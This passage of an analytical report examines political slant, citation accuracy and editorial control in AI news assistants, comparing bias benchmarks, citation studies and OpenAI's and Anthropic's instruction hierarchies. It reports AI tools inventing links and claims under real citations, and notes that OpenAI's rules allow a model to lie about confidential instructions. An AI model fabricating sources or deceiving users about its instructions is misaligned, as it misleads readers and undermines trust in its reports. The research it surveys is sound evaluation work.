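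OpenAI's rules put more emphasis on the user's own reasoning. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes the aim as "defaulting to objectivity while being willing to explore any topic from any perspective". Because objectivity is a default, there is room for a user who wants a one-sided essay. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 and, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organised the new version around five underlying values. These include honesty and support for human agency, but not objectivity or neutrality by name.

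The change to OpenAI's Model Spec is probably smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". According to the new text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The same objection applies to an assistant that arranges accurate facts to lead the user to the conclusion it prefers.

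### Three ways of measuring slant

Published rules describe what a company wants its assistant to do, so outsiders also need a way to measure what it does. Anthropic's method asks a model for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay defending one party's health policy and another defending the rival party's. An AI grader then compares the two responses for depth, effort and willingness to help. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 such pairs, with Claude as the grader. By this measure, Fortune reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed 94% of the time, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Claude did not score highest, which is mildly reassuring given that Anthropic designed the test.

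The method can catch a model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and one reluctant sentence for the other. It doesn't measure whether either response is true, so a model that invented statistics equally for both sides would do well. The method also suits essays better than news. A question like "Has the finance minister resigned?" has no opposing version to compare, and where the evidence favours one side, matching answers would be false balance.

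The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that three newer Claude models scored 99% in October 2026. Scores this high also leave the test almost no room to show improvement or to separate one good model from another. The site, which describes its output as machine-run, found no published count of the pairs, name of the grader or margin of error for that result.

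OpenAI took a different approach in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with versions of each question that ranged from liberal and emotionally charged through neutral to conservative and charged. An AI grader looked for five faults:

- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
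- escalating the user's political language
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing without a good reason

The models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and did worse on charged ones. The test is useful because it can assess a single answer without comparing it to the answer to an opposing question, and because it covers loaded questions, which can lead an assistant to agree or overcorrect.

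The evaluation left out web search because OpenAI treated retrieval and source selection as separate systems. This is a serious gap for news, since much of the slant can come from the pages an assistant reads. OpenAI also defined the faults and graded its own models. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) add in *NewsBench* that OpenAI derived its criteria partly from what models had written, which they consider circular. If every model shares a fault, criteria based on their answers could miss it.

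The third method is to ask ordinary users. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans compare 24 models' answers to 30 political questions and judge which way they leaned. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed with Republicans about this, which makes the finding hard to dismiss as one party's complaint. Asking users also avoids having a company grade itself.

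But the ratings measure perceived slant, which may differ from actual slant. Readers can notice a loaded word, but they can't notice an omitted fact unless they already know it. They may also mark down an accurate answer for contradicting their beliefs. If an answer correctly states who won a disputed election, more supporters of the loser will call it biased, so training an assistant on such ratings would teach it to be vague.

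### NewsBench and its experts

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tried to avoid these weaknesses by having experts write the rules. Its benchmark, NewsBench, which Wilde and colleagues published in May 2026, has 3,135 prompts. People discussing politics on Reddit, forums and social media wrote 1,500 of them, experts wrote 750 to expose particular weaknesses, and the other 885 are synthetic, added to fill gaps and balance the set politically. About a third of the prompts concern current events, and Forum AI replaces roughly 500 each month.

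The experts work in two tiers. Tier 1 consists of senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders, who set the standards in long interviews and rule on difficult cases. Tier 2 experts specialise in a subject, such as a region or a reporting beat, and apply the standards to individual answers. Forum AI then adjusts AI judges until their verdicts resemble the experts', because paying people to grade thousands of answers every month would cost too much.

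For neutrality, a judge first classifies the question, because a fair answer looks different for different requests:

| Type of question | What a neutral answer does |
|---|---|
| Factual | Gives the facts without a partisan frame |
| Directed, where the user asks for one side's case | Makes that case, since refusing would be the failure |
| Loaded | Corrects the false premise or slur without overcorrecting |
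| Normative, such as whether a government should do something | Presents the main positions without steering |
| Open-ended | Uses "nuance" only where the subject is complicated, and not to disguise a one-sided answer |

This improves on tests that treat every political question alike. An essay defending gun control would look biased to a judge who saw only the essay, but it is the right response if the user asked for one. Under the rules, treating weak evidence as equal to strong evidence is also a failure, so an assistant can't pass by presenting two sides of every claim.

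To test whether the standards were clear, Forum AI had experts apply them independently to the same answers. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last column gives an F1 score for how closely the AI judge matched the experts' final labels. The maximum is 1, and the score falls when the judge misses cases or flags the wrong ones.

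| Judgment | Agreement among experts | AI judge's match with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Whether a factual claim is true | 0.39 | 0.75 |

Goldfarb and colleagues set 0.67 as the lowest acceptable agreement among experts. Agreement reached that level for neutrality, fell just short for the direction of lean, and fell far short for factual claims. Surprisingly, experts agreed more about fairness than about facts. Wilde and colleagues found that most of the factual disagreements concerned how strictly to read a claim. One example was a statement that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could know the same facts and still disagree about whether they justify "most".

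The experts all had the same written guidelines, so their agreement of 0.72 on neutrality shows that people can apply the rules consistently but does not show that the rules are right. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that another equally qualified panel might have set different standards.

### What NewsBench found

Forum AI put every prompt to four models in May 2026, with web search available and the same brief instruction to be accurate, concise and open about uncertainty. Wilde and colleagues report these results:

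| Model | Passed on neutrality | No false claims | Source quality (0–100) | Directional lean ratio | Claims per answer | Claims judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 | 12.7 to 1, left | 17.03 | 4.30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 | 4.9 to 1, left | 11.47 | 3.07% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 | 15.5 to 1, left | 13.86 | 0.85% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 | 4.2 to 1, right | 19.00 | 3.62% |

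No model did best on every measure. Claude cited the best sources, yet about four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. GPT-5.5 made the fewest factual errors but failed on neutrality a quarter of the time. Readers therefore can't reliably judge an answer's accuracy by its links or its fairness by its accuracy.

The directional lean ratio counts only answers that failed on neutrality and leaned clearly left or right, and divides the larger group by the smaller. GPT-5.5's ratio of 15.5 means that it had 15.5 left-leaning failures for every right-leaning one. This is easy to misread as a ratio across all its answers, but GPT-5.5 passed on about three-quarters of the prompts, and those answers don't affect the ratio.

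The ratio therefore has to be read together with the failure rate. At most, if every failure had a clear direction, about 24% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left and about 24% of Grok's leaned right. Grok failed more often, but its failures were more mixed in direction, so the two models were about equally slanted by this measure even though one ratio is nearly four times the other.

A large ratio is also unstable because it depends on a small number of answers. On the same assumption, GPT-5.5 gave about 742 left-leaning answers and 48 right-leaning ones. If the judge had classified 20 of the left-leaning answers as right-leaning, the ratio would have fallen from 15.5 to about 10.6. Experts didn't agree closely enough about direction to rule out errors of that size. Still, only very lopsided errors would remove the lean altogether, and the result for three of the four models fits what Westwood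 and colleagues found among ordinary users.

The choice of judges is another concern. The judge for factual claims ran partly on GPT-5.5, the model that then scored best on facts, and the judge for neutrality ran on an earlier version of Claude. A model may overlook errors it would make itself. Forum AI checked its judges on answers from all four companies' models but published one agreement figure for the whole set, so readers can't tell whether a judge graded its own model family more leniently.

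The factual judge also tended to reject claims that experts accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that in 60% of them the judge was right or the claim was at least ambiguous. The judge was wrong in the rest, so the true error rates may be somewhat lower than those in the table.

Newer models have replaced all four, so the table is out of date as a ranking. Outsiders also can't easily check it, because Forum AI describes its categories and only some of its rules. The full decision charts are proprietary, and the company keeps its prompts private so that developers can't train for the test. That is a good reason to hide the prompts but a weaker one to hide the charts, because a developer that trained its assistant to follow good rules on neutrality would be doing what Forum AI wants.

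Some of the published rules also involve contestable editorial choices. NewsBench flags Al Jazeera as state-controlled, along with Russia's RT and China's Xinhua, but not the BBC, NPR or Deutsche Welle. The stated standard is editorial independence, not public funding, and there is a reasonable case for applying it this way. But an assistant that relied on Al Jazeera for a story about Gaza would lose points for source quality, while one that relied on the BBC would not, and many readers in the Middle East would consider that biased.

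### Longer answers and clustered errors

The table also shows how mistakes accumulate in a long answer. Claude made about 17 checkable claims per answer, and 4.3% of them were false. If each claim had the same independent chance of being wrong, the share of answers with no false claims would be 0.957 to the 17th power, or about 47%. The actual share was 58.9%, so the errors must have clustered, with some answers containing several.

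The calculation is approximate because Wilde and colleagues averaged each answer's percentage of false claims, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. Some of the gap also comes from differences in length, because short answers have fewer chances to go wrong. But the other three models show the same pattern, which is unsurprising, since an assistant that wrongly treats Francis as the current pope will probably get the Vatican's recent appointments and statements wrong too.

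One error gives a user good reason to doubt the rest of the answer. A wrong date, for example, may mean that the assistant read an old page, in which case everything else it took from that page is suspect.

Longer answers are riskier for a company because each added claim could be wrong, though the risk grows less than a simple calculation suggests. If errors were independent, doubling the length of Claude's answers to 34 claims each would leave only 22% of them without an error. But errors cluster, so many of the extra ones would fall in answers that already had one, and the drop would be smaller. Grok's individual claims were more accurate than Claude's, but slightly more of its answers contained an error, probably because it made about two more claims in each.

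Shortening an answer can slant it by omission. A one-line reply that burglaries rose 10% makes a single claim and is very likely to be accurate. Adding that burglaries had fallen earlier introduces a second claim that could be wrong, but the reader needs it. An assistant should cut background that wouldn't change anyone's understanding of the answer and keep any fact that one side would complain about losing.

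### Whether neutrality is possible

Jillian Fisher, who also worked on NewsBench, and colleagues argue that no assistant can be politically neutral. They made the case in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2025. They define neutrality as the absence of bias, and argue that people judge bias from their own political position, so an answer that seems neutral to one person will seem slanted to another. Bias also enters through training data, system design and the way users interact with the system, so removing it from one of these would leave it in the others.

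Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose ways for companies to get closer to it rather than give up. An assistant can refuse a question, present several reasonable views, or tell the user that its answer favours one side. A company can apply the same treatment to every political topic. Society can also rely on assistants with different leanings, so that no single one has too much influence. Each method has drawbacks. Refusals can favour one side, as the Oversight Board's tests of political requests showed, and a variety of assistants helps little if each person uses only one.

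A sceptic could reply that the impossibility of perfect neutrality proves very little, since no map is perfectly accurate but people can still tell a good map from a bad one. The argument depends on whether people with different politics can agree that one answer is fairer than another, and the evidence suggests that they often can. Forum AI chose experts with different perspectives, and they agreed fairly well about neutrality once they had common rules. In Westwood and colleagues' study, Democrats and Republicans often agreed on which way an answer leaned.

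If Fisher and colleagues are right, an assistant can't be a neutral conduit for the news, because even borrowing one source's words or putting one report first can favour a side. It can still reduce slant, though not remove it, by holding rival claims to the same standard and not adding its own opinions.

The transparent authority is less open to criticism because it promised to follow the evidence, not to be neutral. An accurate answer about an election result isn't biased just because it disappoints one party. But evidence can't settle whether a tax is fair or a war is justified. On those questions, the authority's verdict is only an opinion, even if it shows its sources. The company can also disclose only the slant it knows about, and it can easily overlook what it omits or which outlets it favors.

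Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that an answer on a controversial topic should have "maximum equal approval". The same percentage of people on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. The answer doesn't have to be free of bias. If one answer about immigration satisfies 80% of one side and 60% of the other, and a second satisfies 65% of each, the second is better by this definition, even though fewer people may approve of it overall. Stray rejects accuracy alone as a standard because it is possible to deceive people using only true facts. He thinks it would be worse to require that an assistant have no effect on anyone's beliefs, because it would have to lie to stop people from changing their minds.

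Equal approval is a good standard for describing a disagreement about values but a bad one for reporting who won an election, because the loser's supporters could force the assistant to hedge by disapproving of the truth. Stray's definition covers only controversial topics, so someone has to decide which topics are controversial. Anthropic's rule about consensus and NewsBench's sorting of questions require the same decision. That decision can't seem neutral to everyone, which supports Fisher and colleagues. An assistant should base it on the evidence, not on how many people dispute the answer.

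Users often ask a factual question and a question of judgment in the same message. If a user asks whether the finance minister has resigned and whether resigning would be right, the assistant should answer the first part from the evidence, even if the ministry dislikes the answer. For the second part, it should give the best case for resigning and for staying, in words that the minister's critics and supporters would each accept as their own.

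## Showing sources, doubts and corrections

The case for the transparent authority depends on whether readers can check its work. If they can't, showing sources makes an answer look reliable without making its mistakes easier to catch.

### What a reader can check

An assistant can show the basis for an answer in at least six ways, and each leaves something out.

| What the assistant shows | What a reader can check | What stays hidden |
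|---|---|---|
| The name of an outlet | Whether the outlet exists | Whether it published the claim, and often who owns it |
| A link | Whether the page supports the sentence | Whether the assistant took the claim from that page, and what else it read |
| A quotation | Whether the exact words appear on the page | Why the assistant chose those words over others |
| A reliability label | How a rating firm scores the outlet | Whether this particular story is right |
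| A degree of confidence | Very little, from a single answer | How often such claims turn out to be true |
| A reason for preferring one source | Whether the reason is a good one | Whether it had any effect on the answer |

Quotations are the easiest to check, because a reader can search the page for the words. Stated confidence is the hardest. If an assistant writes that the finance minister has "probably" resigned, the word is reasonable if the minister later confirms it, and arguably still reasonable if the news agency withdraws its story. A reader would need hundreds of such answers and their outcomes to tell whether the assistant uses "probably" accurately, and users don't have those records. It is more useful to give the facts behind the doubt, such as "two unnamed officials, and no confirmation", because a reader can look those up.

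Suppose an assistant says it preferred another source to a ministry's denial of a resignation because the ministry had an interest in denying it. A reader can judge whether the ministry had that interest, but can't see whether the model weighed the sources that way. A model's description of its own preferences may also be wrong, as it sometimes was in Khan and colleagues' tests. The explanation is still worth giving, because a reader can challenge it.

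Researchers have studied links much more than the other forms, and their results are mixed.

### Do the cited pages support the claims?

Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center published an influential early test, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. The task should have been easy, because an ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results.

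The tools generally guessed when they should have declined to answer. They invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones, and a publisher's licensing deal did not guarantee accurate citations. Companies have since replaced these products, which included Grok-2 and a trial version of Grok-3. The task was also unusual, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. Later studies have tested whether the cited pages support an answer's claims, which matters more to ordinary readers.

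The largest of these concerns AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days from 13 March 2026, each in a fresh browser with no search history. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. The researchers used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages its overview cited.

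| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Loosely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., a time that one page gave for the previous year |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024, or in 2023 according to another cited page |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, when the plan was to loop around it |
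| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |

The last three rows make up the 11% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. An unsupported claim can still be true. In the climate category, only 48% of claims had support, mostly because Google gave live weather figures that had changed by the time the researchers read the cited pages. The researchers also didn't read pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

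Other features of the method make Google look better. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page. The software that extracted the claims also missed about one fact in six, so nobody checked those facts. The checking seems sound, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. In the other two, the software had overstated the support for the claim.

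About 6% of political claims were unsupported, which was better than average, although half of the searches were about sports. Some of Google's links also include some of the cited text, so a browser can jump to the passage. Any company could adopt this, and readers wouldn't have to search a long article for one sentence.

Although 11% of claims lacked support, the average overview made about 13 claims, and 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. A more alarming study by the AI startup Oumi found that about half of AI Overviews contained facts their sources did not support. According to The Decoder, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully back rose from 37% with Google's Gemini 2 model to 56% with Gemini 3, even as accuracy improved. Oumi counted answers and Xu and colleagues counted claims, so the two sets of figures may describe much the same product.

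Harder questions produce worse results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) asked Google 3,611 health questions in September. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that carried a checkable citation. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, Google's overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

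In the spring study, by contrast, 95% of health claims had support. That figure comes from only 74 overviews, which answered short, popular searches, while the questions in the September study averaged 44 words. The September study also used a stricter checker, and its corrected estimate has a plausible range of 45% to 69%. An error rate for AI citations means little unless readers know which questions were asked and how the citations were checked.

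### Why a good citation may not mean a good answer

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, which tests whether better-supported answers are more accurate and complete. They found no relationship. Overviews without citations earned 40% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39%.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC reporting in six languages. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 85% of its responses, but answered 94% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 cited sources in 98% of its responses and answered 85% correctly. Six models are too few to rule out a connection between citing sources and accuracy, but a user can't pick the more accurate chatbot by how often it cites sources.

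Agnoli and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which they could not test: a model may write an answer from what it learned in training and then find pages to attach. There is some evidence from inside a model. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss found that a model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A link may therefore help a reader check a claim without showing how the assistant arrived at it.

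The connection between a claim and its source can weaken further when one AI agent searches, another takes notes and a third writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through such a system. In one case, the search agent made up a claim and the others passed it on, and it reached the reader with citations to real articles that did not contain it. The final agent can also restate an invented detail more vaguely while keeping the citation, making the invention harder to spot. In another case, the final agent accurately repeated another agent's figures for pension funds' investments, but the cited source did not support them.

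A citation can also support a claim that is wrong for the question. Suzgun and colleagues asked models what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the models answered from English-language pages that gave 10–12%. A reader who opened the link would have found the higher figure and felt reassured. For questions in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, so some readers would have had to check the answer in a second language.

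The cited page may itself be AI-generated. For *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos ran detection software on 19,154 pages cited by AI Overviews or similar tools, and it labelled about 16% of them AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and a page written with AI can be accurate. But if one AI system wrote the answer and another wrote the page, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

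### Reliability labels in ChatGPT and Gemini

Only subscribers to NewsGuard's browser extension see its reliability ratings beside each source that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. NewsGuard's May 2026 announcement that the ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses" (NewsGuard, 2026) wrongly suggests that OpenAI and Google added them to their products.

In the announcement's example, ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, when answering a question about Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension displayed NewsGuard's score of 15 out of 100 for TASS. The score is useful, particularly to a reader who has never heard of TASS, but it appeared after ChatGPT had written its answer. It doesn't show which sentences depend on TASS or what the answer would have been without it. NewsGuard's own chatbot applies the ratings earlier, by drawing only on the 12,000 publishers NewsGuard considers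 reliable.

A high score can also give readers too much confidence in an answer. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources was largely independent of how accurately the overview represented them. An assistant could cite an excellent newspaper for something the newspaper never reported, and the label would still show a score near 100.

### What citations and doubts do to trust

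Disclosure is supposed to help people trust good answers more than bad ones. Two experiments from spring 2024 tested how citations affect trust, and one also tested expressions of doubt.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw citations to pages chosen at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

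Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, only about 0.13 points above no citation.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference of 0.13 is small compared with the study's margin of error. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the findings look more certain than they are. Participants checked citations on fewer than a tenth of the answers that had them, and checking meant only hovering over a number to see the web address.

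In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control, immigration and vaccines. The researchers kept the text the same and changed what appeared with it. They measured trust as the average of five ratings on a seven-point scale, and asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend.

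| Change to the answer | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Replacing a valid reference with a bad one | −0.02, not significant | −0.01, not significant |
| Highlighting claims by how certain they are | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Highlighting only the doubtful claims, compared with highlighting both kinds | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Explaining how AI search works | −0.01, not significant | +0.01, not significant |

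Most of these effects are small. References changed trust by less than a tenth of a point, so the experiment doesn't show that links make people believe anything they read. Participants did fail to react to a bad reference, but the researchers replaced only one link in each altered answer, and a participant had to open that link to discover the problem. Ding and colleagues replaced every citation, which may be why their participants did react.

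The most troubling result involves an error that Li and Aral didn't plant. Google's answer about policies to fight inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. References significantly increased trust in this answer too. This was one topic out of nine, but a citation should expose this kind of mistake, and the mistake was clear from the cited article's title.

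In the experiment on showing uncertainty, orange highlighting marked claims with conflicting evidence online, and green marked claims with good references. People trusted highlighted answers less, even when some of the highlighting was green. If the orange claims deserved doubt, less trust was the right response. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether they doubted the orange sentences and believed the green ones. They also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer, which suggests that the colours didn't encourage careful reading.

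In the 2023 experiment on AI fact-checks, uncertain verdicts made people more likely to believe false headlines. An assistant should therefore say which claim it doubts and why, so that readers don't have to guess what a general warning applies to.

Neither of the 2024 experiments systematically compared right answers with wrong ones, and neither tested reliability labels. A better test would give people right and wrong answers, with good and bad links, and measure which answers they believed.

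### Correcting an answer that only one person saw

Some errors will get past every reader. A newspaper can correct the one article that everyone read, but the company behind an assistant has no single text to amend. If the assistant wrongly reported the finance minister's arrest, it might have done so in thousands of private conversations, with "police have detained the minister" in one and "the minister, who is now in custody" in another.

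Companies can often fix an assistant's next answer. ChatGPT's answers about Nicolás Maduro's capture were right two days after it had wrongly said the capture hadn't happened, but that didn't help anyone who never asked again. Links help a little, because anyone who opens one will see any correction the newspaper has made to its article. But the original answer doesn't change, and most people have no reason to return to it.

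A company could publish a log of serious errors, giving the false claim, the correct information, the dates when the assistant was getting it wrong, and the cause. The log would need one entry for each false claim, covering many differently worded answers, because there would be far too many wrong answers to list individually. The Miami Herald reports an estimate that AI Overviews give tens of millions of erroneous answers an hour, based on an error rate of about one in ten and more than five trillion Google searches a year. This seems to assume that every search produces an overview. At the 13.7% rate that Xu and colleagues observed for trending searches, the figure would be nearer eight million an hour.

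Such a log would depend on what people reported and what the company considered serious. It could also spread an accusation to people who had never heard it, so entries about private individuals might have to omit names. Few misled users would read it. Its readers would mostly be journalists, researchers and people the assistant had wrongly accused, who could at least learn that the error had happened.

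Notices would reach users directly. Someone who had asked about voter registration might receive this:

> On Tuesday, I gave you the wrong registration deadline for your state. The deadline is this Friday. Your election office's website has the details.

To send a correction notice, the company would have to search stored conversations for every version of the same mistake. It could split answers into claims, as Xu and colleagues did, but their software missed about one fact in six, and a similar system would leave some misled users without a notice. It would also produce false matches, so a user whose assistant had correctly called the minister's arrest unconfirmed might be told that the answer was wrong. The search is also a privacy problem, because people may not want a company to scan their old conversations about politics. The company also can't reach users who never signed in, and it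 may have nothing to search for users who deleted their conversations.

These drawbacks are worth accepting when an error could still do serious harm, such as a wrong date for a deadline that hasn't passed or a false accusation against a named person. For lesser errors, the company could show a correction when the user next opens the conversation. This is less intrusive, but people who don't come back won't see it.

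Outside monitoring can find errors that a company has missed or would prefer not to publicise. NPR's test of foreign propaganda found such errors in Bing's summaries. But these tests cover a small part of what people ask. NewsGuard's quarterly audit for May 2026 tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims. It appeared on 8 June, too late to help with a breaking story, and readers have to fill in a form to download it.

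Monitoring on a larger scale is difficult without the companies' help. Xu and colleagues needed considerable engineering to record 40 days of one product, from one location and without personal search history. The citations Suzgun and colleagues collected from Gemini included redirect addresses, which take a person who clicks to the right page but don't let an auditor's software identify it. Web pages also change, so an auditor may not be able to tell later what an assistant had read. Companies could solve this by saving a copy of each page with the answer, although publishers might object.

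Xu and colleagues want Google to publish performance targets for each subject and to give independent researchers access designed for audits. Both steps would make it much easier to measure how often the product goes wrong. But auditors mostly send their own questions and don't see users' conversations. If they found a dangerous error, they could warn the public, but only Google could identify the people who had received it.

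## Who sets the editorial line and who can check it

Auditors can find errors in an assistant's answers, but they usually can't see the instructions that produced those answers. The instructions come from several sources. When an answer is disputed, it matters who wrote them, who else could have changed them, and who can make the company correct them.

### How a policy reaches an answer

An editorial policy can pass through five stages before it affects what a user reads.

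| Stage | Who decides | What it can change in a news answer | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | The model's developer | The aims, such as balance on contested questions | The full text |
| Training | The developer | Most habits, including which outlets the model prefers | Very little |
| System prompt | The company that runs the assistant | Tone, sources and how to treat sensitive topics | The text, at a few companies |
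| A business's instructions | A business that builds its own product on the model | Permitted topics, and sometimes a viewpoint | Usually nothing |
| The user's settings | The user | Length, style, viewpoint and remembered facts | Nothing, except to that user |

The published rules are easy to read but don't prove much about what an assistant does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's rules as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' actual behavior. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach a habit that conflicts with it. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. To check compliance, OpenAI released 596 test prompts covering 225 parts of its rules, an average of fewer than three per part. That is enough to reveal a gross failure but too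 few to show that answers about the news stay objective.

OpenAI's staff decide what the rules say. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI has also consulted the public by asking people to rank answers, and it found about 80% agreement between their rankings and those of a model applying the rules. People largely accepted the principle of objectivity, but disagreements clustered around a few subjects, including political content. OpenAI can consider these results when making decisions, but the public has no vote on the rules.

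Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that changing an assistant's system prompt can alter its behaviour quickly, without a full update to the model. A company can therefore change its assistant's editorial line overnight, and users may have no way to tell. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts as of November 2025, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish those for their leading models. The programmer Simon Willison had pointed out that Anthropic's published version left out the descriptions of the model's tools. Those tools include web search, so a reader of the published prompt could miss instructions that matter a great deal for news.

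### What businesses and users can override

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority so that a model knows which to follow when they conflict. There are five levels, from strongest to weakest:

- **Root** rules come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
- **System** rules come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or groups of users.
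- **Developer** instructions come from businesses that build on the model.
- **User** instructions come from the person asking.
- **Guidelines** are defaults that give way even to a hint, such as the context of a request.

OpenAI treats objectivity as a user-level rule, which means both businesses and users can set it aside, but only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's reason is that the assistant's factual stance should not change "based on vibes". Someone who asks for a conservative reading of a budget knows why the answer leans that way.

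The argument is weaker when a business gives the instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the approved answer is "No", followed by an argument. The business knows about the instruction, but OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not.

The rule against avoiding controversial topics is even easier to override. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarising event is "itself a form of agenda", but it makes this rule only a guideline. A business that described its product as family-friendly might therefore get an assistant that avoids news about a war, even if the business never asked for that.

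OpenAI makes a stronger promise for ChatGPT and its other products. It says it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity, and that other companies' customisations of ChatGPT must not introduce biases that would stop users forming informed opinions. This would rule out a secret instruction to favour a candidate. But the promise about system messages does not cover slant from training or search, and the Model Spec makes an exception for adapting to local law. Outsiders also can't check whether OpenAI keeps the promise, because it doesn't publish ChatGPT's full system prompt.

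Anthropic gives the businesses that build on Claude, which it calls operators, similar freedom. Askell and colleagues write that operators can turn off Claude's default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for example in a service that openly provides one-sided material for debate practice. Operators can also restrict the subjects Claude discusses. But they may not have Claude give users false information that could deceive them, or withhold information in ways that damage users' interests.

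If the finance ministry built a public information service on Claude, it could probably tell Claude not to discuss the minister's future, but Claude would still have to tell users that it couldn't help with that subject. The ministry could not have Claude deny a resignation that Claude knew had happened. An instruction to present only the ministry's side falls between these cases. The debate example suggests that one-sidedness is acceptable when users know about it, but users of a government information service would probably expect a fair account.

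The two companies also differ on how far a model may go to protect its instructions. Claude may keep a system prompt confidential but should not deny having one. OpenAI prefers that a model refuse to answer rather than lie, but it prefers even an outright lie to revealing information marked as confidential. OpenAI expects this to matter mainly when users are probing for secrets. Even so, if users of a news product built on an OpenAI model ask whether someone told it to take a side, they can't rely on the model's answer.

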